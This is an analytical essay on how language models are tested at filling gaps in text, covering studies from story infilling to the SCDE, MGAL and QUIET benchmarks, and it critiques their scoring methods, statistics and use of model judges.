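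Donahue and colleagues also replaced one sentence in each of 100 five-sentence stories with a model's sentence and asked people to find it. People missed the infilling model's sentence 45% of the time. When people had written all five sentences, readers missed the designated one 78% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing. A model that didn't use the text after the gap fooled people 41% of the time. With about 100 answers per model, that four-point difference could easily be chance, so fooling a reader isn't good evidence that a model used the later text.

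Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar method to much larger models in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022). They split half of the training documents at two random points and moved the middle part to the end. The resulting models learned to infill and still predicted ordinary text as well as models trained without this change. To grade long answers, the team removed parts of computer programs and tested whether the completed programs worked, which can't be done with stories.

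Diffusion language models, a newer alternative, start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in any order, using the text on both sides. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting* (July 2026) removed a sentence from each of 249 medical reports and measured how much the later text helped. It helped the diffusion model about 3.5 times as much as it helped a left-to-right model.

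The drawback of diffusion models is that someone usually has to set the number of tokens in advance. In *DreamOn* (2026), a standard diffusion model did much worse at restoring sentences from ROCStories when the preset length was wrong. In *Predict, Don't Iterate*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the length from the surrounding text. Both papers score prose by how much of its wording matches the original, although Donahue and colleagues had rejected such measures for infilling in 2020. They pointed out that "a sandwich" is as good an answer as "leftover pasta" but shares no words with it.

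### Four endings that all fit

Ashida and Sugawara (2022), in *Possible Stories*, built a dataset around the fact that a story can continue in several ways. In one story, Cindy plants vegetables, knows there are hungry groundhogs nearby and puts up a short fence. The dataset offers four endings (the second and last are shortened):

- The groundhogs climbed over the fence and ate her seedlings.
- The ground animals were kept out, but something was still eating her vegetables.
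- She put spikes on the fence to avoid groundhogs and it worked.
- No groundhogs climbed over the fence, and Cindy had a good harvest.

The first ending is the original, but nothing in the story rules out the others. Each question adds a condition that selects one ending. If the question asks for the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops, the answer is the good harvest. If it asks what would happen if there were other hungry animals, the answer is the second ending.

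There are 4,533 such questions about 1,313 stories. When three people voted on each answer, they got 92.5% right, and a language model trained on the dataset got 88.5%. Without the question, the model scored 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the endings alone helped little. But without the story, it still scored 86.4%. For example, anyone can pick the best outcome for Cindy's crops by reading the four endings. One question writer told the researchers that writing questions that required the story was practically impossible.

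The same endings show what goes wrong when a tester scores a freely written answer by its likeness to the original. ROUGE-1, a common measure, counts the words two texts share:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in one text + words in the other)

The original ending has 10 words. The good harvest, as shortened above, has 12 and shares six of them ("groundhogs", "climbed", "over", "the", "fence" and "and"), so it scores 12/22 = 0.55. The ending in which something else eats the vegetables has 13 words but shares only "the" and "her", so it scores 4/23 = 0.17. The good harvest is the opposite outcome for Cindy, yet it scores more than three times as high as the ending with a similar outcome. All of these endings fit the story, but the measure doesn't take that into account.

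### The masked-sentence study

In *What am I missing here?*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim measured likeness and fit separately. They removed one sentence from each of 400 ROCStories stories, 400 recipes and 400 Wikipedia articles, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write replacements. They measured likeness with ROUGE-1 and with BLEURT, a trained program that compares meaning. For fit, one person compared the original and the model's sentence in context, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called it a tie. The likeness scores below are averages over the three models, and the preferences are totals over 150 comparisons for each kind of text.

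| | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | No preference | Preferred the model's | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.39 | 100 | 23 | 27 |
| Recipes | 0.33 | 0.51 | 91 | 17 | 42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.19 | 0.33 | 110 | 10 | 30 |

The models' sentences for stories were very different from the originals but fit about equally well. In one story, someone used to run around a pond, and a year later finds nothing but dirt. The original ending is "I was surprised." GPT-4o wrote "A long drought had caused the water to evaporate completely." This ending scores poorly on similarity to the original, but many readers would prefer it.

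Wyatt and colleagues suggest that passages more like the original fit less well, because the models came closest to the original in recipes but lost more comparisons there. The Wikipedia results don't support this. The models' passages were least like the original there, yet when the judge had a preference, it chose the original three times out of four. A simpler explanation is that recipes and encyclopedia articles contain facts and steps that a writer can get wrong, while a five-sentence story leaves more room for invention.

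Some of the models' sentences did disrupt the story. Gemini opened one story with "I had built them a wonderful cat condo", leaving the reader to work out who "them" referred to. The original opening introduced the cats and their boredom.

A close match may also come from memory. Given a story about a man who eats peanuts and feels less hungry, Gemini restored the missing opening sentence exactly, "John is feeling a little hungry," even though the remaining sentences call him only "he". John is a common name, so this could be luck, but the researchers think the models had probably seen ROCStories in training.

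The paper's results can't establish its conclusion that models struggle with long-range dependencies. Low similarity to the original text is expected when many sentences could fit the gap, and the researchers had no people attempt the task for comparison. The evidence on how well the models' text fits comes from a single judge, who was also one of the researchers, and for stories it favours the models.

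### Connect the DOTs

A larger study from September 2026, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, by Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, replaced the human judge with a language model. Its 9,142 items come from 3,823 texts, each with one, two or three adjacent sentences removed:

| Source | Texts | Items | Average sentences per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 |
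| Stories written for photo sequences | 1,000 | 1,182 | 5 |
| News articles | 975 | 2,728 | 33 |
| Wikipedia | 848 | 2,232 | 40 |

Twenty open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters wrote the missing text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then read each text with its gap and the model's answer, but not the original sentences, and gave marks from 1 to 5 for five qualities:

- fluency, meaning natural and grammatical language
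- faithfulness to the context, without contradictions or unsupported claims
- coherence with the text on both sides
- consistency with the story's characters, timeline, tone and causes
- informativeness, which means supplying what is missing instead of something vague or repeated

The average over the five was about 3.8 with clear instructions. Asking the ten largest models to reason step by step made almost no difference (3.82 against 3.80), and asking them to consider alternative events lowered the average to 3.64.

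Almost all the answers with very low marks were for short texts. When the first three sentences of a five-sentence story were missing, up to 16% of answers averaged below 2, compared with less than 2% in texts of 20 sentences or more. Such a short story leaves the model only two sentences to work from, while a long article still has plenty of text beside the gap. The researchers' method of choosing gaps did not ensure that an answer had to agree with anything further away.

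This study and the masked-sentence study both used models from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable, and neither study shows how well they fill a gap.

### A small model beats a large one

The most surprising result is that Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest score of all the models, 4.02, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached only 3.71. These are each model's best scores under five sets of instructions, and they came from different sets. Comparing the two models under the same instructions makes the gap larger in most cases:

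| Instructions | Gemma 2B, judge | Llama 70B, judge | Gemma 2B, likeness | Llama 70B, likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 3.75 | 3.71 | 0.286 | 0.314 |
| Guess the missing sentences | 4.02 | 3.64 | 0.342 | 0.375 |
| With position and number of sentences | 3.99 | 3.65 | 0.337 | 0.375 |
| The same, as a list | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.338 | 0.371 |
| List with solved examples | 3.57 | 3.37 | 0.284 | 0.258 |

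(The likeness score is an average of five measures, including ROUGE-1.)

Both models did worst when given solved examples, probably because the examples had answers of one or two words, such as "fox" for "The quick brown ____ jumped over the lazy dog", while the task required whole sentences. Hossain and colleagues suggest instead that the examples drew attention away from the story.

Gemma's lead is unlikely to be luck, because average scores varied by only a few hundredths of a point when the researchers had four of the models, including Gemma, write their answers five times. The researchers explain the lead by arguing that infilling depends more on sensitivity to context and following instructions than on model size, and that large models can drift from the story.

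The likeness scores make this explanation doubtful. If the large models were drifting from the story, their answers would probably be less like the original. With the second set of instructions, the judge's marks for Gemma fell as the model grew, from 4.02 with 2 billion parameters to 3.83 with 9 billion and 3.79 with 27 billion. Likeness to the original rose over the same three models, from 0.342 to 0.365. Llama 70B also wrote closer to the original than Llama 8B and got lower marks.

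The judge may instead have favoured the smaller models' style. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while a model acting as judge strongly favoured the machine stories. A judge with that bias would tend to penalise answers that resemble the human original. This is only a possible explanation for Gemma's lead, but it is easy to test by having the judge mark the original sentences too. "I was surprised", from the story about the pond, would presumably lose marks for informativeness.

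### Whether the marks track coherence

The likeness measures and the judge gave almost unrelated rankings of the models. The strongest correlation between any likeness measure and the judge's marks for any of the five qualities was a Kendall's tau of 0.14. Without ties, that means the two rankings put about 57% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The strongest correlation for coherence was 0.09. The likeness scores are therefore not evidence for or against the judge's marks.

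The judge's marks are better compared with those of two researchers, who marked 300 answers on the same five qualities. The judge's marks correlated with theirs at 0.60 and 0.56 on average. The paper describes this as close to the agreement between the two researchers, which was 0.65. But that figure is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people give the same mark after allowing for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with a correlation. The researchers agreed least on consistency with the story (0.49), the quality most related to long-range coherence.

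Some of the answers that the paper presents as high-quality examples have obvious faults:

- **Fluency:** An answer about a tennis player breaks off with "he decided to learn how to". The judge gave it 5 for fluency.
- **Coherence:** A story begins "Erin loved to play football" and, after the gap, continues "He stopped playing football with them." The model wrote that Erin was injured in a game, which leaves "them" without anyone to refer to. The judge gave it 5 for everything.
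- **Faithfulness:** In an article about a small town, the sentence before the gap puts non-family households at 25.7% of the total. The model wrote that people living alone made up 28.6% of households. That is impossible, because someone living alone counts as a non-family household. The judge again gave 5 for everything.

The last two faults involve sentences right beside the gap, so the judge missed breaks in local coherence. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a passage can get full marks and still have faults.

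Changing the judge can also change the result. Hossain and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite re-mark a tenth of the items for two pairs of models. For one pair, it agreed almost exactly with the original judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that Gemma 2B led a 32-billion-parameter model by about 0.22 points. For the other, GPT-4.1-mini had put Mistral-Nemo 0.13 points ahead of OLMo-2-13B, but Gemini put it 0.18 points behind. This 0.31-point swing is nearly as large as Gemma's 0.38-point lead over Llama 70B, which Gemini didn't check.

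Other studies report similar agreement between model judges and people. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), the best of three model judges had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median score from three people, about as high as one person's correlation with the other two (0.40). Its lowest correlation, 0.34, was on whether the story was logical. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that model judges match people well when ranking systems but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Averaging over thousands of answers helps with ranking because it removes random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for one style of writing.

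A tester can check more directly whether a judge's marks depend on coherence by keeping the answer fixed and changing the story. Suppose a model ends Omar's story with "Omar swam back to the boat." The judge should give this a low mark for consistency if the opening says that he never learned to swim, and a higher one if the opening is changed to say that he swam for his school. If the mark stays the same, the judge isn't using the opening, even if its marks correlate well with people's.

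## Choosing sentences for several gaps in one text

Language exams have students choose the missing sentences from a list, which avoids the problem of judging freely written answers. The examiner removes several sentences from a text and mixes them with one or more distractors, and the students decide which sentence belongs in which gap. The sample task in Cambridge English's *B2 First Reading and Use of English Part 6* (2008) has six sentences missing from a newspaper article about a ballet dancer's work. Egis' *Cambridge B2 First Reading Test 1*, a practice paper for the same exam, offers seven sentences for six gaps. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the version in China's college entrance exam as "Five out of Seven".

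All the gaps share one pool of sentences, so the right sentence for one gap is a wrong answer for every other. The examiner therefore needs only one or two distractors for the whole text, and most of the wrong answers at any gap come from the original author. Students who can recognise a distractor still have to work out where the other sentences go.

### The SCDE dataset

*SCDE* (Kong, Gangal and Hovy, 2020) turned this exam format into a test for language models. Its 5,959 passages come from websites that archive English exams from Chinese schools. A typical passage has about 320 words, five gaps and seven candidate sentences. Teachers chose the gaps and wrote the distractors. Most of the published examples are advice or explanation rather than stories, and cover subjects such as improving memory or getting enough sleep.

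Kong and colleagues sorted 500 of the gaps by the kind of reasoning they call for:

| Reasoning | Share of gaps | Text near the gap | Right sentence, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 18% | A teacher holds up a glass of water, and students give answers in grams | The teacher asks how heavy the glass of water is |
| Paraphrase | 19% | A coffee maker would save a quarter of an hour | Reconsider the 15 minutes you spend queuing at the café |
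| Inference | 42% | In May you can have a good time with your family | There is no school in the first week of May |
| Summary | 20% | A list that includes friends, food and a bed | Learn to appreciate small things |

The paper's main example gives advice to students who are going abroad. These are its candidate sentences, shortened:

- A. Studying their language.
- B. That would be a very bad start to your time abroad.
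- C. Following local trends will make it less obvious that you're a foreigner.
- D. Set up a bank account, get insurance and find an apartment.
- E. It helps to read about the country's history and culture.
- F. You need to prepare a lot.
- G. Packing your clothes.

The second gap follows advice not to research tourist spots, because "You won't go there as a tourist, but as a student." Sentences C and E could both come next, C because a student may not want to stand out. Kong and colleagues explain that a reader can tell E fits better only after reading the entire passage, which is about learning various aspects of a country.

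The sentence after the gap is enough to identify E. It begins "In addition, read about their laws", which makes sense only if the writer has just recommended reading about something else, as in E. A reader can fill the other gaps from nearby sentences too. The third gap needs a heading, and both A and G look like headings. Only A fits, because the next sentence warns against trying to graduate without knowing the basics of the language.

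### Guessing and elimination

With seven candidates for the first gap, six for the second and so on, the number of possible assignments is

7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,520

A random assignment gets 5 × 1/7 ≈ 0.71 gaps right on average. It gets none right 48% of the time, and it uses an average of 5 × 2/7 ≈ 1.43 distractors.

Students who know some of the answers have better odds on the rest, because each sentence they place leaves fewer to choose from. A student who knows *k* answers and guesses the rest can expect *k* + (5 − *k*)/(7 − *k*) right answers.

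| Gaps known | Expected right answers | Chance of getting all five | Expected right answers without distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 in 2,520 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 in 360 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1 in 60 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1 in 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 1 in 3 | 5 |

In a passage about memory, a sentence recommending relaxation techniques, considered alone, could fit the first, third or fifth gap. But the fifth gap needs the sentence that begins "In summary", and the first needs a sentence about students with memory problems, so the relaxation sentence must go in the third. One mistake leads to another, because a sentence placed in the wrong gap is no longer available for the right one.

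This dependence is weaker than the link between the opening and ending of Omar's story, because each exam gap has one right sentence, whatever the student chose for the others.

Kong and colleagues tested how much elimination helps, using a version of BERT they had trained on the dataset. When it filled the gaps from left to right without reusing a sentence, it got 66.6% of them right. When it compared all possible assignments of sentences to gaps and chose the one with the highest total score, it got 71.7%. They concluded that the gaps "need joint answering". But the total was the sum of separate scores for each gap, so the system never checked whether two of its chosen sentences agreed.

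### Scores per gap and per passage

These tests can be scored by the percentage of gaps filled correctly or, more strictly, by the percentage of passages with every gap filled correctly. On SCDE, BERT filled every gap correctly in 29.9% of passages, while people hired through Mechanical Turk did so in 56.3%. The same people filled 87.1% of individual gaps correctly.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sentence Cloze Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, used a test with about ten gaps per passage and measured both the share of gaps filled correctly and the share of passages with every gap correct. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, trailed people by 13.6 points on gaps and by 52 points on whole passages. Cui and colleagues took the larger difference as a sign that researchers should pay more attention to getting the whole passage right.

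Arithmetic explains much of that difference. If a solver fills each gap correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of filling all *n* gaps in a passage correctly is *pⁿ*. The table compares this prediction with the actual scores.

| Test and solver | Gaps right | Complete passages predicted | Complete passages, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCDE*, BERT | 71.7% | 19% | 29.9% |
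| *SCDE*, people | 87.1% | 50% | 56.3% |
| Chinese test, RoBERTa | 81.7% | 13% | 23.0% |
| Chinese test, best competition entry | 90.8% | 37% | 57.6% |
| Chinese test, people | 95.3% | 61% | 75.0% |

The formula predicts a difference of 48 points between RoBERTa and people even if both treat every gap separately. All the solvers completed more passages than predicted, probably because some passages are easy throughout and because elimination helps with the last few gaps. A low passage score is therefore not additional evidence that a model fails to follow the text across gaps. The passage score is useful because guessing adds almost nothing to it, but a single ambiguous gap can make a solver fail the whole passage.

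All of these model scores are now out of date. By 2023, GPT-4 scored about 93% on the multiple-choice English questions that Zhang and colleagues took from the Chinese entrance exam. The questions included the "Five out of Seven" format, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report a separate score for it.

### What the rest of the passage added

To see how much context the gaps required, Kong and colleagues also trained and tested BERT on parts of each passage.

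| Text available to BERT | Gaps right | Complete passages |
|---|---|---|
| Previous sentence | 47.2% | 8.5% |
| Next sentence | 54.2% | 11.2% |
| Both neighbouring sentences | 66.5% | 25.2% |
| All earlier sentences | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| All later sentences | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| All earlier and later sentences | 71.7% | 29.9% |

BERT filled two-thirds of the gaps correctly using only the two neighbouring sentences, and the rest of the passage added only 5.2 points. This supports the paper's claim that the task requires more than the immediate neighbours, but only for a small share of gaps. A stronger model or a person might gain more from the full passage. BERT scored the text before and after the gap separately, with a limit of 256 tokens per input, so part of a long passage was sometimes cut off. Kong and colleagues didn't test people with only the neighbouring sentences, so we don't know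 how much the rest of the passage helps them.

The teachers' distractors made the test harder. Replacing them with random sentences from other passages raised BERT's score from 71.7% to 77.9%, and removing them raised it to 80.9%. But removing them also leaves fewer sentences to choose from, so the comparison with random sentences is better evidence of the teachers' skill.

Kong and colleagues describe the dataset as free of artefacts by design, because a system that can spot distractors still has to place the remaining sentences. They also trained a classifier to spot distractors without seeing the passage. It reached 38% on F1, a score that combines the share of distractors it flagged with the share of flagged candidates that were distractors. Roughly 27% of the candidates are distractors, so flagging every candidate would score about 42%. The classifier therefore seems to have learned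 little, though its F1 score doesn't rule out that it reliably found a few distractors.

Besides spotting distractors, a model that sees only the candidates could sometimes guess which gap a sentence fills. In one passage, the candidate "Thanks for your nice letter" plainly belongs in the first gap, and in the memory passage "In summary" belongs in the last. An equivalent of the ending-only baseline would have to put the sentences in order without the passage, which Kong and colleagues didn't try.

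### Two datasets with stories

The passages in the Chinese test of Cui and colleagues come from stories, mostly fairy tales and other children's books. Each passage has about ten gaps and thirteen candidate sentences. The distractors are sentences from elsewhere in the same story, so they mention the same characters and nobody had to write wrong answers for the test.

The paper illustrates the format in English with Snow White. The magic glass tells the Queen that Snow White is the most beautiful of all, and the text continues "When the Queen heard this, ____". The candidates include "she was very angry" and "she was very happy". The right choice depends on what the glass has just said and on the Queen's vanity, which the story has already established. Cui and colleagues never removed the first sentence of a passage because it often introduces the topic. They didn't measure how many gaps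 depended on that sentence or on any other distant one.

*Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2017) presents CLOTH, a dataset built from English exams in Chinese schools, with missing words instead of missing sentences. Each of its 99,433 gaps has its own four options, so using a word in one gap doesn't eliminate it elsewhere. People chose correctly 85.9% of the time when they saw the whole passage and 71.3% when they saw only one sentence. A language model improved only from 69.5% to 70.7% when its context grew from one sentence to three.

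CLOTH's sample story contains a pair of linked gaps, probably by accident. Nancy arrived for her first day at work and found a bunch of ____ on her desk. They were fresh, and she ____ them and they were sweet. "Flowers" and "smelled" fit the gaps as well as "grapes" and "ate" do, until Nancy thinks, two sentences later, that somebody has sent her flowers.

### Nine or twelve gaps in a long report

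*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the shared-pool format to United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in six languages. GPT-4 selected nine or twelve sentences from different parts of each report and wrote one or two distractors by changing details. The models therefore chose from ten or fourteen sentences, so random guessing would fill 7–10% of the gaps correctly.

Li and colleagues tested twelve models from 2025. Averaged over the six languages, Mistral Small 3.2 scored highest at 32.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 30.6%. English scores were often much higher, and the paper breaks down the English errors. The last column here leaves out gaps that the models failed to fill.

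| Model, English reports | Right | Not filled | Sentence from another gap | Distractor | Right among filled gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 8.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9% | 14.7% | 22.4% | 10.1% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 40.6% | 4.3% | 40.3% | 14.8% | 42.4% |
| Grok 4 | 29.2% | 31.4% | 32.0% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.5% | 31.1% | 34.5% | 9.0% | 37.0% |

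Grok 4 scored 11 points below Mistral Small overall, but the two models were equally accurate on the gaps they filled. Models most often skipped gaps near the beginning of a report, far from the instructions and candidate sentences at the end. They also tended to choose the same options repeatedly, especially A and B. The published instructions told models not to write out their reasoning and didn't mention that each sentence could be used only once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how well models follow instructions.

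They attribute many of the wrong choices to surface clues, such as repeated names and dates, but their main example is unconvincing. A report begins by saying that a working group met from 7 to 18 April 2008. In the official answer, the next sentence says that the group adopted its report on Algeria on 16 April. Models often chose the sentence saying that it reviewed Algeria on 14 April, which is at least as natural, since the review came first. A clearer mistake was putting a list of regional organisations where the text needed a sentence introducing regional cooperation.

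The gaps may not test long-range coherence, even though the reports are long. Li and colleagues asked for the sentence that best fits the local context, and they gave the models that classified the errors only the paragraph with the gap and the adjacent paragraphs. Accuracy on their question-answering task fell from 73% to 31% without the document, but they didn't run the same test for the missing sentences.

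## Filling many linked gaps freely: the QUIET benchmark

Bo Zou and Chao Xu released QUIET (Quality Understanding via Interlocked Evaluation Testing) in May 2026. A model fills 36 gaps in a mystery story in its own words, and its early answers limit which later ones make sense. Unlike the tests with a shared pool of sentences, QUIET has no answer key. Zou and Xu want to measure creativity, so a model gets a higher score for an answer that fits the story and is also unusual.

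### One story in seven groups

Members of the team wrote the story in Chinese and kept it off the public internet, which should prevent contamination. The gaps range from single words to whole passages and fall where a writer has a real choice to make, such as a character's motive or a turn in the plot. Zou and Xu divided them into seven consecutive groups of 7, 5, 5, 10, 4, 2 and 3 gaps. They also wrote 20 constraints. Each constraint applies to a whole group because many answers mean little on their own.

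The first group introduces the narrator. In paraphrase, it goes like this:

> There is something wrong with my brain, and the main symptom is ____. It has got worse with age, and now I ____ every day. But thanks to ____ I can do ____, which ordinary people can't, because only a person who ____ could bear the constant ____. To stay out of trouble I have to ____ each day and keep it on me.

The seven answers together have to satisfy five constraints:

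- The brain problem causes pain.
- The narrator's job results from the problem or depends on it.
- The job is difficult, and ordinary people can't do it.
- It involves something that ordinary people couldn't tolerate.
- The narrator carries an object that helps with the work or with living normally.

Suppose a model decides that the narrator constantly smells burning, which brings on headaches and drowns out every other smell. The narrator can therefore clean sewers without noticing the stench. The object could be a small bottle of scented oil that stops the burning smell for an hour, or an oxygen cylinder that does the same. Both satisfy the first group's constraints, but the next two groups add constraints on the same object:

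| Later constraint | Bottle of oil | Oxygen cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2: the object fits in a coat pocket | Easy | Very hard |
| Group 2: the narrator also loses a second object connected with it | The dropper | The mask |
| Group 3: the narrator can make a temporary one, but only from special materials | Oil from a rare resin | Very hard |
| Group 3: there is a backup of an "archival" kind that works only for a while | A sample in a clinic's files | An old cylinder in a museum |

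The cylinder is an acceptable choice in group 1, but it leaves the model almost no good answer in group 2. Zou and Xu draw these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each group to the next. Further arrows run from group 1 to later groups, because group 1 determines the narrator's condition, job and object.

### Calibrated surprise and the chain rule

The scoring rests on a theory from Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, who argue that the best choices in a story are unexpected in advance but almost inevitable given everything else in it. They express this as mutual information:

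I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the writer's choice, and Y is all the demands of character, plot, wording and theme. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the narrator could carry any of 16 equally likely objects, H(X) is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the rest of the story leaves only two, H(X | Y) is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 3 bits.

For a series of choices, the chain rule splits the total into one term per choice:

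I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) = Σ I(Xₖ; Y | X₁, …, Xₖ₋₁)

Each term is the information that one choice adds to the choices before it. Zou and Xu conclude that early choices contribute most because they constrain more of what follows, and that group 1 therefore matters most in QUIET.

The chain rule is correct, but it doesn't imply this. Suppose two gaps have two equally likely answers each, and Y is whether the answers agree. The first answer alone gives no information about Y, so its term is 0 bits. The second answer then determines Y, so its term is 1 bit. Linked gaps are often like this. For example, "Omar swam for his school" is neither right nor wrong as an opening until someone writes the ending.

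The theory also holds that a choice satisfying every constraint must be surprising. In Zou and Xu's illustration, four independent constraints each allow a fifth of the possible choices, so only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, satisfy all four. But those few may include the most obvious choice, such as a key when a character has to open a locked front door quietly with something from a pocket. QUIET does score how well a choice fits the story separately from how much it surprises the reader.

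For evidence, Zou and Xu compared 20 literary passages with versions that a team member had made more formulaic. They used a small language model to calculate how much the preceding text raised each passage's probability, which is the same calculation as the gain rule for scoring endings. All 20 originals had a higher gain than their rewritten versions. However, the team member had deliberately weakened the passages' ties to the story, so this result was likely from the start. The English originals came from published authors, including Stephen King, and a model that has memorised a passage will also show a large gain.

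### Retrospective sensitivity

Zou and Xu's other theoretical idea is retrospective sensitivity, written ρ(Xₜ). It describes how far the verdict on a choice depends on what comes after it. That Omar never learned to swim looks like an idle detail until he falls into the lake. They argue that single-gap tests such as the Story Cloze Test and HellaSwag assume ρ ≈ 0, which amounts to

quality of Xₜ given the earlier text ≈ quality of Xₜ given the whole story

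QUIET avoids the assumption because the judges see a finished story. This is an advantage over scoring a story's opening before the rest exists. It is less of an advantage over the Story Cloze Test, where the gap is the last sentence and no later text could change the judgment, or over infilling tests with a single gap, which also show the text on both sides.

### How the score works

The score for a group combines two numbers:

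score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

Three language models judge satisfaction: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Each gives every constraint a whole-number score from 0 to 5. If an answer breaks an explicit requirement, such as one containing "must" or "cannot", the judge can give at most 1. The satisfaction score is the average over the judges and the group's constraints, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

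Surprise involves no judge. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages the embeddings of all twelve tested models' answers to the same gap and measures how far each answer is from that average:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity to the average answer

Zou and Xu divide each distance by the largest one for that gap, so the most unusual answer gets 1. A group's surprise score is the average over its gaps.

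In the first group, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a satisfaction score of 0.92 and a surprise score of 0.470, so it earned 0.92 × 1.470 = 1.35 out of a possible 2. The total is the sum of the seven group scores. A model would need full marks from every judge and the most unusual answer in all 36 gaps to reach the maximum of 14.

### Results for twelve models

Each model received the story with its gaps in a new conversation and completed it in one go.

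| Model | Satisfaction | Surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.763 | 0.643 | 8.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.706 | 0.697 | 8.44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.677 | 0.771 | 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.757 | 0.589 | 8.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.693 | 0.689 | 8.18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.691 | 0.679 | 8.11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.726 | 0.584 | 8.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 8.03 |
| Hy3 preview | 0.684 | 0.607 | 7.67 |
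| Qwen Max | 0.649 | 0.679 | 7.62 |
| ERNIE 5.1 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 7.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.538 | 0.720 | 6.44 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, years older than the other models, came last by a full point. Zou and Xu take this as evidence that QUIET can separate generations of models, though most tests of language ability could do that. They acknowledge that it separates the newer models less well. Second and fourth place are only 0.06 points apart, and because the test used one story and one attempt per model, a second attempt could easily reverse their order.

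Zou and Xu also recalculated the ranking with other formulas. When they halved the weight of surprise or raised it by half, the rank correlations were at least 0.84, and GPT-3.5 stayed last throughout. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on how the formula combines the two scores. But every version used the same answers and embedding distances, so this stability doesn't show that the surprise score measures creativity.

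### The missing consistency check

QUIET's most distinctive feature is that its gaps depend on each other, but the reported totals contain no separate score for whether the answers agree. Zou and Xu designed such a score but left it for future work. For each linked pair of gaps, a model would estimate the probability that the later answer meets a written criterion for agreeing with the earlier one.

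Consistency still affects the total indirectly, because some constraints refer back to earlier answers. For example, a judge must know what the object is to decide whether it fits in a coat pocket. But a contradiction that no constraint mentions, such as a change in the narrator's age, may not lower the total.

Even an answer that contradicts a stated constraint can lose few marks. In the last group, Gemini 3.1 Pro used medicine as the key object, although the constraints rule out anything that someone could make on the spot. The answer got full marks on an earlier three-level scale. On the six-point scale, Gemini scored 0.87 for the group, still the joint highest of the twelve models. Zou and Xu explain that averaging hides the mistake when one or more judges miss it.

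Zou and Xu describe satisfaction as a matter of logic rather than taste. But on their marking scale, an answer that fully satisfies the constraint without flaws gets 4, and only one that is also "elegantly executed" gets 5. A flawless but plain answer therefore scores 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 depends on a judge's opinion of the writing.

### Judges who disagree, and who also competed

The judges often disagreed about how well an answer satisfied a constraint. Zou and Xu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

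α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judges' alpha over the 240 combinations of model and constraint was 0.270, so they disagreed 73% as much as they would have by chance. Zou and Xu call this moderate, but *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) sets out the usual convention, under which anything below 0.67 is low. For comparison, in *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models mark existing datasets by their original guidelines. Alpha was 0.375 for medical conversations, 0.577 for news summaries and 0.659 for chat.

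The ranking can still be useful despite the low alpha. Alpha tends to be low when most answers are of similar quality, as they may be here, because there is little real variation for judges to agree on. Each model's satisfaction score also averages 60 marks, which cancels out many random errors. And if one judge is stricter than the others with every model, alpha falls but the order of the models doesn't change. Comparing the rankings based on each judge's marks alone would show how much the disagreement matters.

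A bigger problem would be a judge that favours particular models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini marked their own stories, and the third judge belongs to the same family as the two models that came first and second. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied this kind of bias with requirements that a program could check, such as using no commas. When an answer broke a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. A panel of five judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

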